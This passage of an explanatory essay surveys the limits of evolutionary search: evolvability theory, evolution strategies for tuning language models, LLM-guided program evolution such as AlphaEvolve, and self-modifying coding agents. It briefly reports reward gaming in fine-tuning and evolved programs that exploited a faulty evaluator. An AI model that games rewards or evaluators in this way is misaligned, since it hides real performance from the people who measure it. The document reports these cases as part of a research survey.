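Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a much lower limit that he first published in 1995, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation even with sexual reproduction. It applies to the genetic information expressed in some part of an organism's body or behaviour and depends on the selection pressure on that part, whereas in MacKay's model all of the selection acts on the G bits being counted. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts a square-root rate under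 random mating and perfect selection, and suggests that Worden's assumptions may exclude that case. MacKay's model refutes a universal limit of one bit per generation, but it doesn't establish how close real species come to the faster rate.

### Which functions can evolve

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which kinds of behaviour can evolve in a reasonable time. In his model, an organism is a function that takes n yes-or-no conditions, such as whether certain chemicals are present, and produces a yes-or-no response. Every combination of conditions has an ideal response. Fitness is the proportion of situations in which the organism responds ideally minus the proportion in which it doesn't, so a perfect organism scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0.

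In each generation, a mutation procedure proposes variants, and selection estimates their fitness from a sample of situations. A clearly better variant then replaces the organism, or if there is none, a variant that is about equally good does. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if a single mutation procedure can bring fitness close to 1 with high probability for every function in the class, from any starting point. The numbers of variants, situations and generations it uses must grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. This standard is generous, since the running time for the five-bit gap is also polynomial.

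Valiant proved that simple conjunctions, which answer yes only when every condition in a given set holds, are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose the ideal response is yes exactly when conditions 1 and 2 both hold. An organism that always responds yes scores −0.5, one that checks only condition 1 scores 0.5, and one that checks both scores 1. Because partly correct organisms get intermediate scores, selection can build the function step by step.

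He also proved that parity functions are not evolvable under the same distribution. A parity function outputs yes when an odd number of the conditions in a particular set hold. If the ideal function is the parity of conditions 1 and 2, an organism that checks only condition 1 is right exactly half the time and scores 0. An organism that uses the parity of any other set of conditions also scores 0, so selection has no basis for favoring one of these organisms over another, much as in the needle problem.

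A better mutation procedure wouldn't solve this. When all combinations of conditions are equally common, no organism can score at least 0.001 in absolute value on more than a million parity functions. With 100 conditions, there are 2^100 such functions. If selection cannot detect scores smaller than 0.001, the search would have to test on the order of 10^24 organisms to find an arbitrary parity function.

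Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each situation and its ideal response give an equation about which conditions matter. Slightly more than 100 random situations are usually enough to solve for all 100 unknowns. Selection can't do this because it uses only the average over many situations.

Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) made this limit exact. Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a computer can learn it efficiently from *correlational statistical queries*. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how closely it agrees with the target on average, without seeing individual examples. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because measuring a variant's fitness is itself such a query. To prove the converse, Feldman constructed organisms that store the answers to earlier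 queries and mutations that test the next query.

The equivalence also shows that, for any fixed distribution of situations, evolution in Valiant's model can produce everything that is learnable from general statistical queries. Michael Kearns (1998) introduced this broader kind of query in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. General statistical queries cover many learning methods that use averages over data, but parity can't be learned from them either. Feldman also showed that no single mechanism can evolve conjunctions under every possible distribution.

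The positive results allow the mutation procedure to be any efficient program, including one that runs a learning algorithm inside the genome, so they don't show that biological mutation or an ordinary genetic algorithm could achieve the same results. The result on parity applies to every mutation procedure, but only if the procedure has to work for the whole class of parity functions. An organism could still start with one particular parity function built in. Selection could also make progress if it rewarded intermediate steps, such as computing the parity of two conditions before the parity of three.

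### A single peak that takes exponentially long to reach

Search can also be slow when every step is an improvement and there is only one peak. Consider this landscape of three-bit strings:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A search that starts at 000 and always makes the best single-bit flip goes through 001, 101 and 111 before reaching the peak at 110. This takes four steps, although fitness also rises at every step of the two-step route through 010.

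*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) constructs larger single-peaked landscapes in which such detours multiply, so the number of steps to the peak grows exponentially with the number of genes, even though a short uphill route exists from every starting point. Kaznatcheev calls these landscapes *semismooth*, meaning that a mutation may help in one genome and harm in another, but no two mutations each reverse the other's effect. The result assumes that beneficial mutations arise rarely enough to spread one at a time.

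Kaznatcheev showed that if finding local optima is computationally hard in general, no efficient evolutionary process can quickly find even a local optimum on every landscape with several peaks. This includes processes that use recombination or temporarily accept lower fitness, and it holds even when each gene's contribution depends on only two other genes. The hardness assumption is unproved, but most complexity theorists believe it, as they do the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP.

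These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes exist, but not that they are common in nature or engineering. Kaznatcheev points to possible evidence from nature in a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, where fitness follows a power law, rising more and more slowly without levelling off. This fits a landscape whose peaks are out of reach. But *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) explains the same curve over 50,000 generations by competition between beneficial mutations and the shrinking benefit of each new one. The curve is therefore weak evidence for hard landscapes.

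Even on a hard landscape, a population can improve steadily for a long time without reaching a peak. In the three-bit example, every step of the detour raises the score, so an engineer who needed only a score of 4 could stop halfway.

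## Evolving the weights of neural networks, compared with gradient descent

Training a neural network with a billion weights means choosing a billion numbers, and a single score provides very little information about any of them. Gradient descent instead calculates how each weight affects the score. Backpropagation, the standard way to do this, takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once. Evolution strategies use only the scores, so researchers long doubted that they could train large networks. Since 2025, however, several groups have used them to tune language models with billions of weights, in some cases with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step.

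### The update and what it estimates

Let θ be the vector of d weights and f(θ) its score. In each step, the computer draws N noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N, whose entries come independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It scales the noise by a small number σ, scores the N noisy copies, and averages the noise with the scores as weights:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ f(θ + σε_i) ε_i

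The number α sets the step size. This average estimates the gradient of a smoothed score J(θ), which is the mean of f(θ + σε) over all possible noise. To see why, write J as an integral of f(x) times the probability density of x, where x has a Gaussian distribution centred on θ. Moving θ changes only the density, which is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/(2σ²)). Its derivative with respect to θ is the density times (x − θ)/σ², and (x − θ)/σ² equals ε/σ. Therefore:

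∇J(θ) = mean of f(θ + σε) × ε/σ

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that f can have jumps, because the derivation never differentiates it. Suppose a network has a single weight and passes a test only if that weight is above 0. At −1 the score is flat, so gradient descent gets no direction from it. With σ = 1, about 16% of noisy copies pass, and J has a slope of 0.24, so the update raises the weight on average. However, the search climbs J instead of f. A tall peak much narrower than the noise hardly affects J, so the search may settle on a lower, broader one.

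In practice, programmers first subtract the mean score of the copies. Otherwise, if every copy scores about 0.6, the raw formula gives every copy's noise nearly the same weight and moves θ mostly at random. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns them into *z-scores*, and absorb the remaining factor of 1/σ into α.

### Why extra weights should make it worse

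Suppose the score rises at a constant rate along the gradient and doesn't change in any perpendicular direction. Each noise vector has one component along the gradient and d − 1 perpendicular to it, all of about the same size. The score depends only on the component along the gradient, but the update includes all of them.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) that, for updates with z-scores, the movement across the gradient is typically √((d − 1)/N) times as long as the average movement along it, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long. Making the two equal would take about 7 billion copies. If the score is differentiable, backpropagation finds the gradient with roughly as much computation as scoring three copies.

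Evolution had already worked on much smaller networks. In 2017, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* showed competitive results on reinforcement-learning tasks. The computation was easy to divide among many computers, which only had to exchange scores and the random seeds needed to recreate the noise. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) used a genetic algorithm on networks with more than four million weights, then the largest that a traditional evolutionary algorithm had evolved. These networks did well at Atari games and at making a simulated humanoid walk.

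The populations were large for the size of the networks. Sarkar and colleagues say the largest population in the 2017 evolution-strategies paper was 1,440, while a later group cites the paper among studies that used 10,000 or more. Either figure made it seem infeasible to evolve a model with a thousand times as many weights.

### Tuning language models with 30 copies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) perturbed every weight of language models that were already trained, using 30 copies per step. One task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 4, 6 and 10 can make 31 as 4 × 6 + 10 − 3. The reward depends only on the finished answer, not on individual steps of reasoning.

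In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies brought Qwen-2.5-7B to 66.8% on Countdown, compared with 57.5% for Dr.GRPO, the best reinforcement-learning method in the comparison. Dr.GRPO is a variant of GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. Evolution strategies also raised a 3-billion-weight model from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, and a 14-billion-weight model from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Qiu and colleagues report less gaming of the reward as well.

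The advantage over reinforcement learning is smaller elsewhere. On standard mathematics benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues claim only that evolution strategies are competitive, and one of the three rival models had trained on different data. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues compared the two methods in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), using models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On grade-school mathematics problems, evolution strategies typically caught up with reinforcement learning when each model had two attempts per problem, and did better with more attempts. This result gives someone who needs only one answer no clear reason to switch to evolution strategies.

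Reinforcement learning is the fairer comparison here because, like evolution strategies, it has to estimate a direction from samples. Whether an answer is correct doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can't differentiate such a reward directly. Reinforcement learning randomises each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes, while evolution strategies randomise the weights once and leave them fixed for the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues suggest that randomising the weights makes the estimate less noisy when answers are long, but they say direct evidence is still missing.

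### Why so few copies can be enough

The calculation that gave a ratio of 15,000 is correct, but sideways movement does no harm if the score is flat in those directions. The harm depends on how the score curves, meaning how quickly it falls as the weights move away from their current values.

Suppose the score curves downwards by the same amount c in k directions and is flat in the others, and that its slope along the gradient is G. If we ignore curvature along the gradient itself, an update with z-scores changes the score on average by about:

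αG − c × k × α²/(2N)

The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient, and the second is the loss from random movement in the curved directions. With the best choice of α, the improvement per step is G²N/(2ck), which does not depend on the total number of weights. If only 1,000 of 7 billion directions are curved, progress per step can be 7 million times greater than if all of them are.

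In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a small set of strongly curved directions in the landscape around a pretrained language model governs improvement, and that this set does not grow in proportion to the model. They tested models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on three question-answering tasks and found that small populations continued to contain copies that performed better than the parent.

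Finding better copies proves little by itself, because about half of all sufficiently small changes help on any smooth slope. The result is more informative because the models differ fourteenfold in size, and the same noise per weight produces a larger total change in a larger model. If total curvature grew with the number of weights, better copies should become rare in larger models. But the loss in the formula depends on the product ck, so many slightly curved directions would do as little harm as a few strongly curved ones. Measuring the full spectrum of curvatures would distinguish these two cases, but Liang and colleagues did not measure it.

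Other evidence suggests that only a few directions are important. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that tuning a pretrained model through a small number of values can work as well as tuning all its weights. The paper calls the number needed the *intrinsic dimension*. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more recent result in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters.

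*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same geometry. When the population is small, most of the update is perpendicular to the best direction, so the weights can move a long way without much progress, and training can become unstable. The method therefore searches only a small space built from directions already known to improve the model. The concern is reasonable for long runs, since the model can lose other abilities as its weights drift in flat directions, but Qiu and colleagues obtained gains without reducing the space.

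### Better parents from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on Sudoku and Countdown for 500 steps, scoring the parent alongside its 30 copies. Early on, many copies beat the parent. Later, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving, which suggests that the method does not work simply by finding a good copy and moving towards it.

Their settings help explain how this is possible. Each copy differed from the parent by noise of size 0.001 per weight, while α was 0.0005. Averaging over 30 copies leaves noise of about 0.00009 per weight in the update, 11 times less than in a copy. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance moved, so it falls about 120-fold. The update still moves 0.0005 along the gradient, half as far as a copy whose noise is one standard deviation in the right direction.

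This requires some bad copies to be worse than others. Dailey and colleagues scored 300 noise vectors at several sizes and found that those that did relatively well at large sizes also tended to do so at small ones. With smaller noise, more copies were better than the parent, but training was slower because the differences between copies were harder to detect. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, though less well than averaging all of them.

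The (1+1) algorithm would be stuck here, since it rejects every child that scores below its parent. Evolution strategies can make progress because they use the scores of bad candidates, too, to compute each update.

### Coarse rewards and small populations

The population size needed also depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between copies. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied a version that tests noise in pairs, adding it to the weights in one copy and subtracting it in the other. The update uses only the difference between the two scores. If the reward is the number of correct answers to 16 questions, both copies may get the same number right, and the pair then gives no information about which way to change the weights.

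If q is the probability of such a tie, all N pairs tie with probability q^N. For a 1.5-billion-weight model and 16 questions, Cho and Han measured q as 0.19, so two pairs both tie less than 4% of the time. For a 7-billion-weight model and only four questions, q was 0.495, and it took five pairs to bring the probability that all of them tie below 5%. A reward based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer varies continuously and almost never ties. Earlier work had tuned models on that kind of reward with a single pair.

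Two pairs still failed in practice when Cho and Han used z-scores. With two unequal values, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so a lucky one-question difference moves the weights as far as a ten-question difference. Without this normalisation, two pairs were enough to improve the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight models on both tasks tested. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, improved on the easier task but not on mathematics. Cho and Han don't claim that two pairs are enough in general.

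The problem is worse when a model never produces a correct answer. All of its copies then score zero, so q is 1, and adding more copies that also score zero doesn't help. A pass-or-fail reward for hard puzzles can therefore tune a model that sometimes succeeds, but it gives almost no guidance to a network with random weights.

### Cheaper noise for larger populations

When a population has to be large, the noise takes a lot of computing time. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each copy needs 16.8 million random numbers for its own noise, and the computer spends much of its time moving them through memory.

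Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that builds the noise from two thin matrices, A and B. In the smallest case, *rank one*, each is a single column of 4,096 numbers, and the noise in row i and column j is A_i × B_j. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of noise then takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All copies can also share the multiplication by the original weights, and then each adds its own small correction. At large populations, EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models and reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

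Although each copy's noise has this restricted form, the average over many copies does not. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the cost in accuracy. For an m × n matrix and a score that changes linearly, the squared error of the estimated gradient, relative to the gradient's own squared length, is:

(mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r)/N

Here r is the rank, and with ordinary Gaussian noise the numerator lacks its last term. At a width of 4,096, rank-one noise increases the error by only 0.098%. But the term mn remains, so EGGROLL reduces the computation each copy needs without reducing the number of copies needed for an accurate gradient.

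Restricting the noise can also change where the search goes. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a landscape in which rank-one updates move away from a local maximum, even with an infinite population. This can't happen if the score is a quadratic function of the weights, and the leading error shrinks with σ²/r. The risk therefore comes from noise large enough to reach beyond the region where a quadratic approximates the score well. They didn't show that this happens in language models. They also replaced EGGROLL's paired copies with single ones, which did significantly better in 11 of 14 tuning comparisons given equal time and significantly worse in none.

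### Tuning a capable model and evolving one from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a language model from random weights. The model was a small recurrent network, with six layers of width 256, that read text one character at a time and carried forward a summary of what it had read. It stored its weights as 8-bit integers, and its only activation function was the clipping of numbers that grew too large. Backpropagation is poorly suited to such a network, but evolution strategies only require running it.

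The network reached a test score of 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better, with populations of up to 1,048,576 copies. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached 3.58 when trained by stochastic gradient descent. Guessing uniformly among all byte values would score 8, while large language models usually score about 1 or less on ordinary text.

This shows that evolution strategies can stably train a language model from scratch, but not that they train better than gradient descent, because the two models also differed in architecture and number format. In addition, the transformer was trained with a plain form of gradient descent instead of the adaptive methods common in practice. Evolution also required a lot of computation for such a small model. Each copy processed 100 characters per update, so the largest population processed about 105 million characters per update.

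Dailey and colleagues trained another network from random weights with only 16 copies per step. It had 60,000 weights and learned to recognise handwritten digits. So a small population is sometimes enough without pretraining, at least on an easy task. Sarkar and colleagues found that they needed large populations for their language model, though it was far smaller than the models others tuned with 30 copies.

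The tuning experiments started with models that gradient descent had already trained to predict enormous amounts of text, which gave them much more than a good arrangement of curved and flat directions. A run of 500 steps with 30 copies per step produces 15,000 scores. If each score is the number of correct answers out of 800, it provides less than 10 bits, so the whole run provides less than 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. The weight changes depend only on these scores and random noise. By comparison, a 7-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 14 gigabytes.

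Nineteen kilobytes of feedback may be plenty for making a model use abilities it already has, and reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers works with similarly little. But nineteen kilobytes is far too little to supply the vocabulary, facts and grammar that the model learned in pretraining. Evolution strategies could get more feedback by scoring text prediction, as EGGROLL did, but they would still reduce each copy's results on all its text to a single number. Backpropagation uses the same text to calculate a separate correction for every weight.

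## Language models as the source of variation: programs and agents

LLM-guided program evolution uses a trained language model, with its weights fixed, to rewrite programs, so what the model learned in pretraining shapes every mutation. Researchers have used this method to find new mathematical constructions, and Google reports using it to improve parts of its chips. But a language model that can improve a program can often write a good one from scratch, so it isn't obvious how much evolution adds.

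### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, established the pattern. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe it as an evolutionary procedure that pairs a pretrained language model with a systematic evaluator. For AlphaEvolve, a user supplies instructions, a simple initial program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

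1. The system draws earlier programs from a database.
2. It puts them into a prompt together with the instructions.
3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. The evaluator runs the program and gives it a score.
5. The system ranks the programs that work and adds the best to the database.

The database is often divided into *islands*, populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. It may also use *MAP-Elites*, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell. Both techniques stop a single successful program from dominating the search.

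Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to evolve programs instead of solutions. Their example is finding a graph with 50 vertices and as many edges as possible, but no triangles or cycles of length four. An ordinary local search adds and removes single edges, whereas FunSearch would change a Python program that generates the whole graph. Calling a language model takes far more compute than changing an edge, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. The best graph has a short description as code, but many of the messy graphs that are local optima may not, so the new representation changes the fitness landscape, much as the inversion operator did for eight-bit strings.

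AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus start a search that goes through millions of candidates with little compute.

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines using millions of samples from small models, and larger models did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models.

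### Results that others can check

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also report the failures, so their results are better evidence than a list of successes alone.

One improvement concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional space with p points along each axis, where p is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction showing that this many points are enough:

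p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into a form the proof checker Lean could verify. The advance is small, because the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and differed only in a remainder of order p.

A second problem is to find how low the peak can be when a non-negative function with area 1 on an interval of length 1/2 is convolved with itself. Any such function gives an upper bound, which anyone can check by calculating the peak of the convolution. The best upper bound had been 1.50992. AlphaEvolve reached 1.505, according to *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026). The answer could be as low as 1.28.

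The practical uses are harder to check because the source, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), is the company's own account. It reports that the system produced a circuit design that went into the next generation of Google's AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, which had previously taken people months. On a problem in running electricity grids, AlphaEvolve helped raise the share of cases in which a neural network found a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. It also helped reduce errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google DeepMind doesn't give the number of unsuccessful attempts or compare AlphaEvolve with simpler ways of using the same language models.

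### Does evolution beat asking again?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal made that comparison with two very simple methods. In *independent sampling*, the language model gets the same request many times. In *sequential sampling*, the model writes a batch of programs, is shown a random selection of those that ran without errors, and writes another batch. Both methods use scores only to pick the best program at the end, not to choose what goes into the prompt.

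AlphaEvolve's source code is not public, so the comparison used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. All used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, with little expert advice. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied with it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two.

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, so the result doesn't establish that sequential sampling is better. But it is evidence against ShinkaEvolve having a large advantage at this budget. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with the runs, so it is less likely that the system was badly configured.

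The way people set up a problem made a larger difference. On the uncertainty inequality, a problem where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large.

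Advice in the prompt matters too. ShinkaEvolve found a particular bound on packing circles in a square in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one of three without them. When Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for certain sets related to Kakeya sets, it made far less progress until they told it how small a set was possible, and then it found sets of that size. The evaluator did not change within either experiment. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve well. The people who prepare a search may therefore deserve credit for much of what it appears to achieve.

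### What a proposal costs

Researchers usually compare methods by the number of programs each method proposes. But an evolutionary prompt contains the parent program and often several others, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They compared logs of 600 evolutionary runs (40 for each combination of three strategies and five tasks) with 8,000 independent samples per task, all using GPT-5 mini.

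An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens on average as an independent sample (16,000 to 39,000, compared with 4,000 to 6,000). The table gives evolution's advantage over sampling, first with equal numbers of proposals and then with equal numbers of tokens.

| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% → 27% | 33% → 28% | 32% → 23% |
| Planning data broadcasts | 2% → −1% | 5% → 5% | 6% → 5% |
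| Packing circles | 2% → 1% | 4% → 4% | 4% → 4% |
| Scheduling transactions | 3% → 2% | 4% → 4% | 3% → 2% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Repeating the two mathematical tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same split.

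Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of how search effort is counted. Their figures support a weaker claim, because changing the accounting reduces the average advantage only from 9% to 7%. On most tasks, the advantage was already small when the methods were compared at equal numbers of proposals. On one task, removing programs that exploited a faulty evaluator had a much larger effect, reducing an apparent fivefold advantage to 2%.

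The comparison also favours sampling. The 8,000 samples covered only about a fifth of the tokens in the evolutionary logs, so the comparison had to stop when sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks but evolution was still improving. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds. A few per cent can matter a great deal when the aim is to set a record. AlphaEvolve's improvement from 1.50992 to 1.505, for example, is only 0.3%.

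A month earlier, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, had found that the ranking of the three strategies depends on the budget. On the broadcast task, EvoX came last when each strategy had one run and first when each kept the best of 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget for scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Such reversals weaken any comparison based on a single run, including the one with ShinkaEvolve. They are also a reason for caution about claims like the one in *CodeEvolve* (2025), which reports that its new system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems.

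According to Oved and colleagues' summaries, two other papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Automated discovery has no universally superior harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues varied the parts of such systems at matched budgets and found no configuration that was best in every case. In *Hill sampling for test-time scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren argue for dropping archives and complicated frameworks and simply sampling edits to the best verified solution. Their method is close to the (1+1) algorithm with a language model as its variation operator, so it is still a simple form of evolutionary search.

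### When iteration pays

A simple model shows why the task makes such a difference. Suppose a good program needs k separate ideas, and a fresh sample contains each one independently with probability 1/10. Independent sampling then needs 10^k samples on average. If evolution keeps every idea it finds, and each proposal adds the next missing idea with probability 1/10, it needs 10 × k proposals on average. If a proposal uses six times the resources of a sample, this is equivalent to 60 × k samples.

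With two ideas, sampling needs 100 samples and evolution needs the equivalent of 120, but with four, sampling needs 10,000 and evolution 240. Evolution has this advantage only if the evaluator raises the score for each added idea. If the score rises only when all four are present, selection does not favor candidates that have only the first, as in the needle-in-a-haystack problem.

The Heilbronn results fit this model, since Oved and colleagues found that editing a good program kept improving results on that task. The kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, may be another example. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while neither ShinkaEvolve nor the two sampling methods exceeded 438 on a 20-dollar budget. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap doesn't establish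 that long evolution made the difference.

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, found a clearer benefit from evolution for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. On their scale, 0% is a simple baseline and 100% is a reference program with access to the true state of the radio channels. On test data not used in the search, independent prompting scored 16.3%, evolution from scratch 32.1%, and evolution from an existing program 51.0%. The methods had equal numbers of proposals but not of tokens, so longer prompts may explain some of the difference.

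The same doubt applies more strongly to Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution*, which compares its evolved results with those of the base models but not with repeated sampling at the same cost. Evolution raised the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on a public set of visual puzzles from 12.1% to 34.0%, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%.

Iteration can also help because the model learns something between attempts. Most of these systems give the model only earlier programs, their scores and perhaps some comments. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring, and compared this with the same system without experiments.

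One task was to place items of different sizes, as they arrived, into as few bins as possible. In one run, the agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where the standard rule wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for even the smallest item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent then estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, given its remaining capacity, and built a new rule from these estimates. On hidden test cases, this first submission reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55% to 5.39%.

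Across three language models, experiments reduced the final excess by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. On a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop, the average result was also better with every model. In five of six cases, AgenticEvolve needed at most 20 evaluations to match the final quality OpenEvolve reached after 180 iterations.

AgenticEvolve's advantage is less consistent when the systems are compared at equal cost. It was better than OpenEvolve with two of the language models and about equal with the third. It beat the version without experiments on bin packing, but on job scheduling it fell behind early and caught up only at larger budgets. Peng and colleagues kept the evolutionary machinery the same in both versions, so the gain comes from the experiments and not from better selection. Experiments can show why a program wastes space, which can't be learned from the single number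 an evaluation returns.

### Evolving the agents themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop to evolve coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

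The search started with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each iteration, the system chose a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examined logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature, and added it to its own code. If the resulting agent ran and could still edit code, the system added it to the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

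After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained finer editing tools. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among the results.

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the first agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not lead to better modifications. Progress soon levelled off. In another version, each agent was built from the latest working one instead of from the archive, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Both versions ended up performing worse than the full system. The archive also kept agents that scored below their parents, which the (1+1) algorithm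 would have rejected. Two of these agents were ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent.

Neither comparison tests the full system against independent samples at equal cost. The improvements seem real, because they carried over to other models and tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's result. But the first agent was deliberately basic, which left room for easy gains. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent that matched the best verified open-source agent of the time but not the best closed ones.

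The language model's weights and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents stayed fixed. Some successors relax or refine parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides the search with a measure defined over a *clade*, an agent and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, another 2026 system, which also makes the procedure for self-modification editable.

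### How blind such a search still is

Selection in these systems is as blind as in the (1+1) algorithm, but the variation is directed, more strongly in some systems than in others. In independent sampling, only the model's training and the request guide the variation. An evolutionary prompt also gives the model programs that have already done well. An agent that runs experiments can trace a weakness to its cause and design a change to fix it, which is what Turing expected the human experimenter to do.

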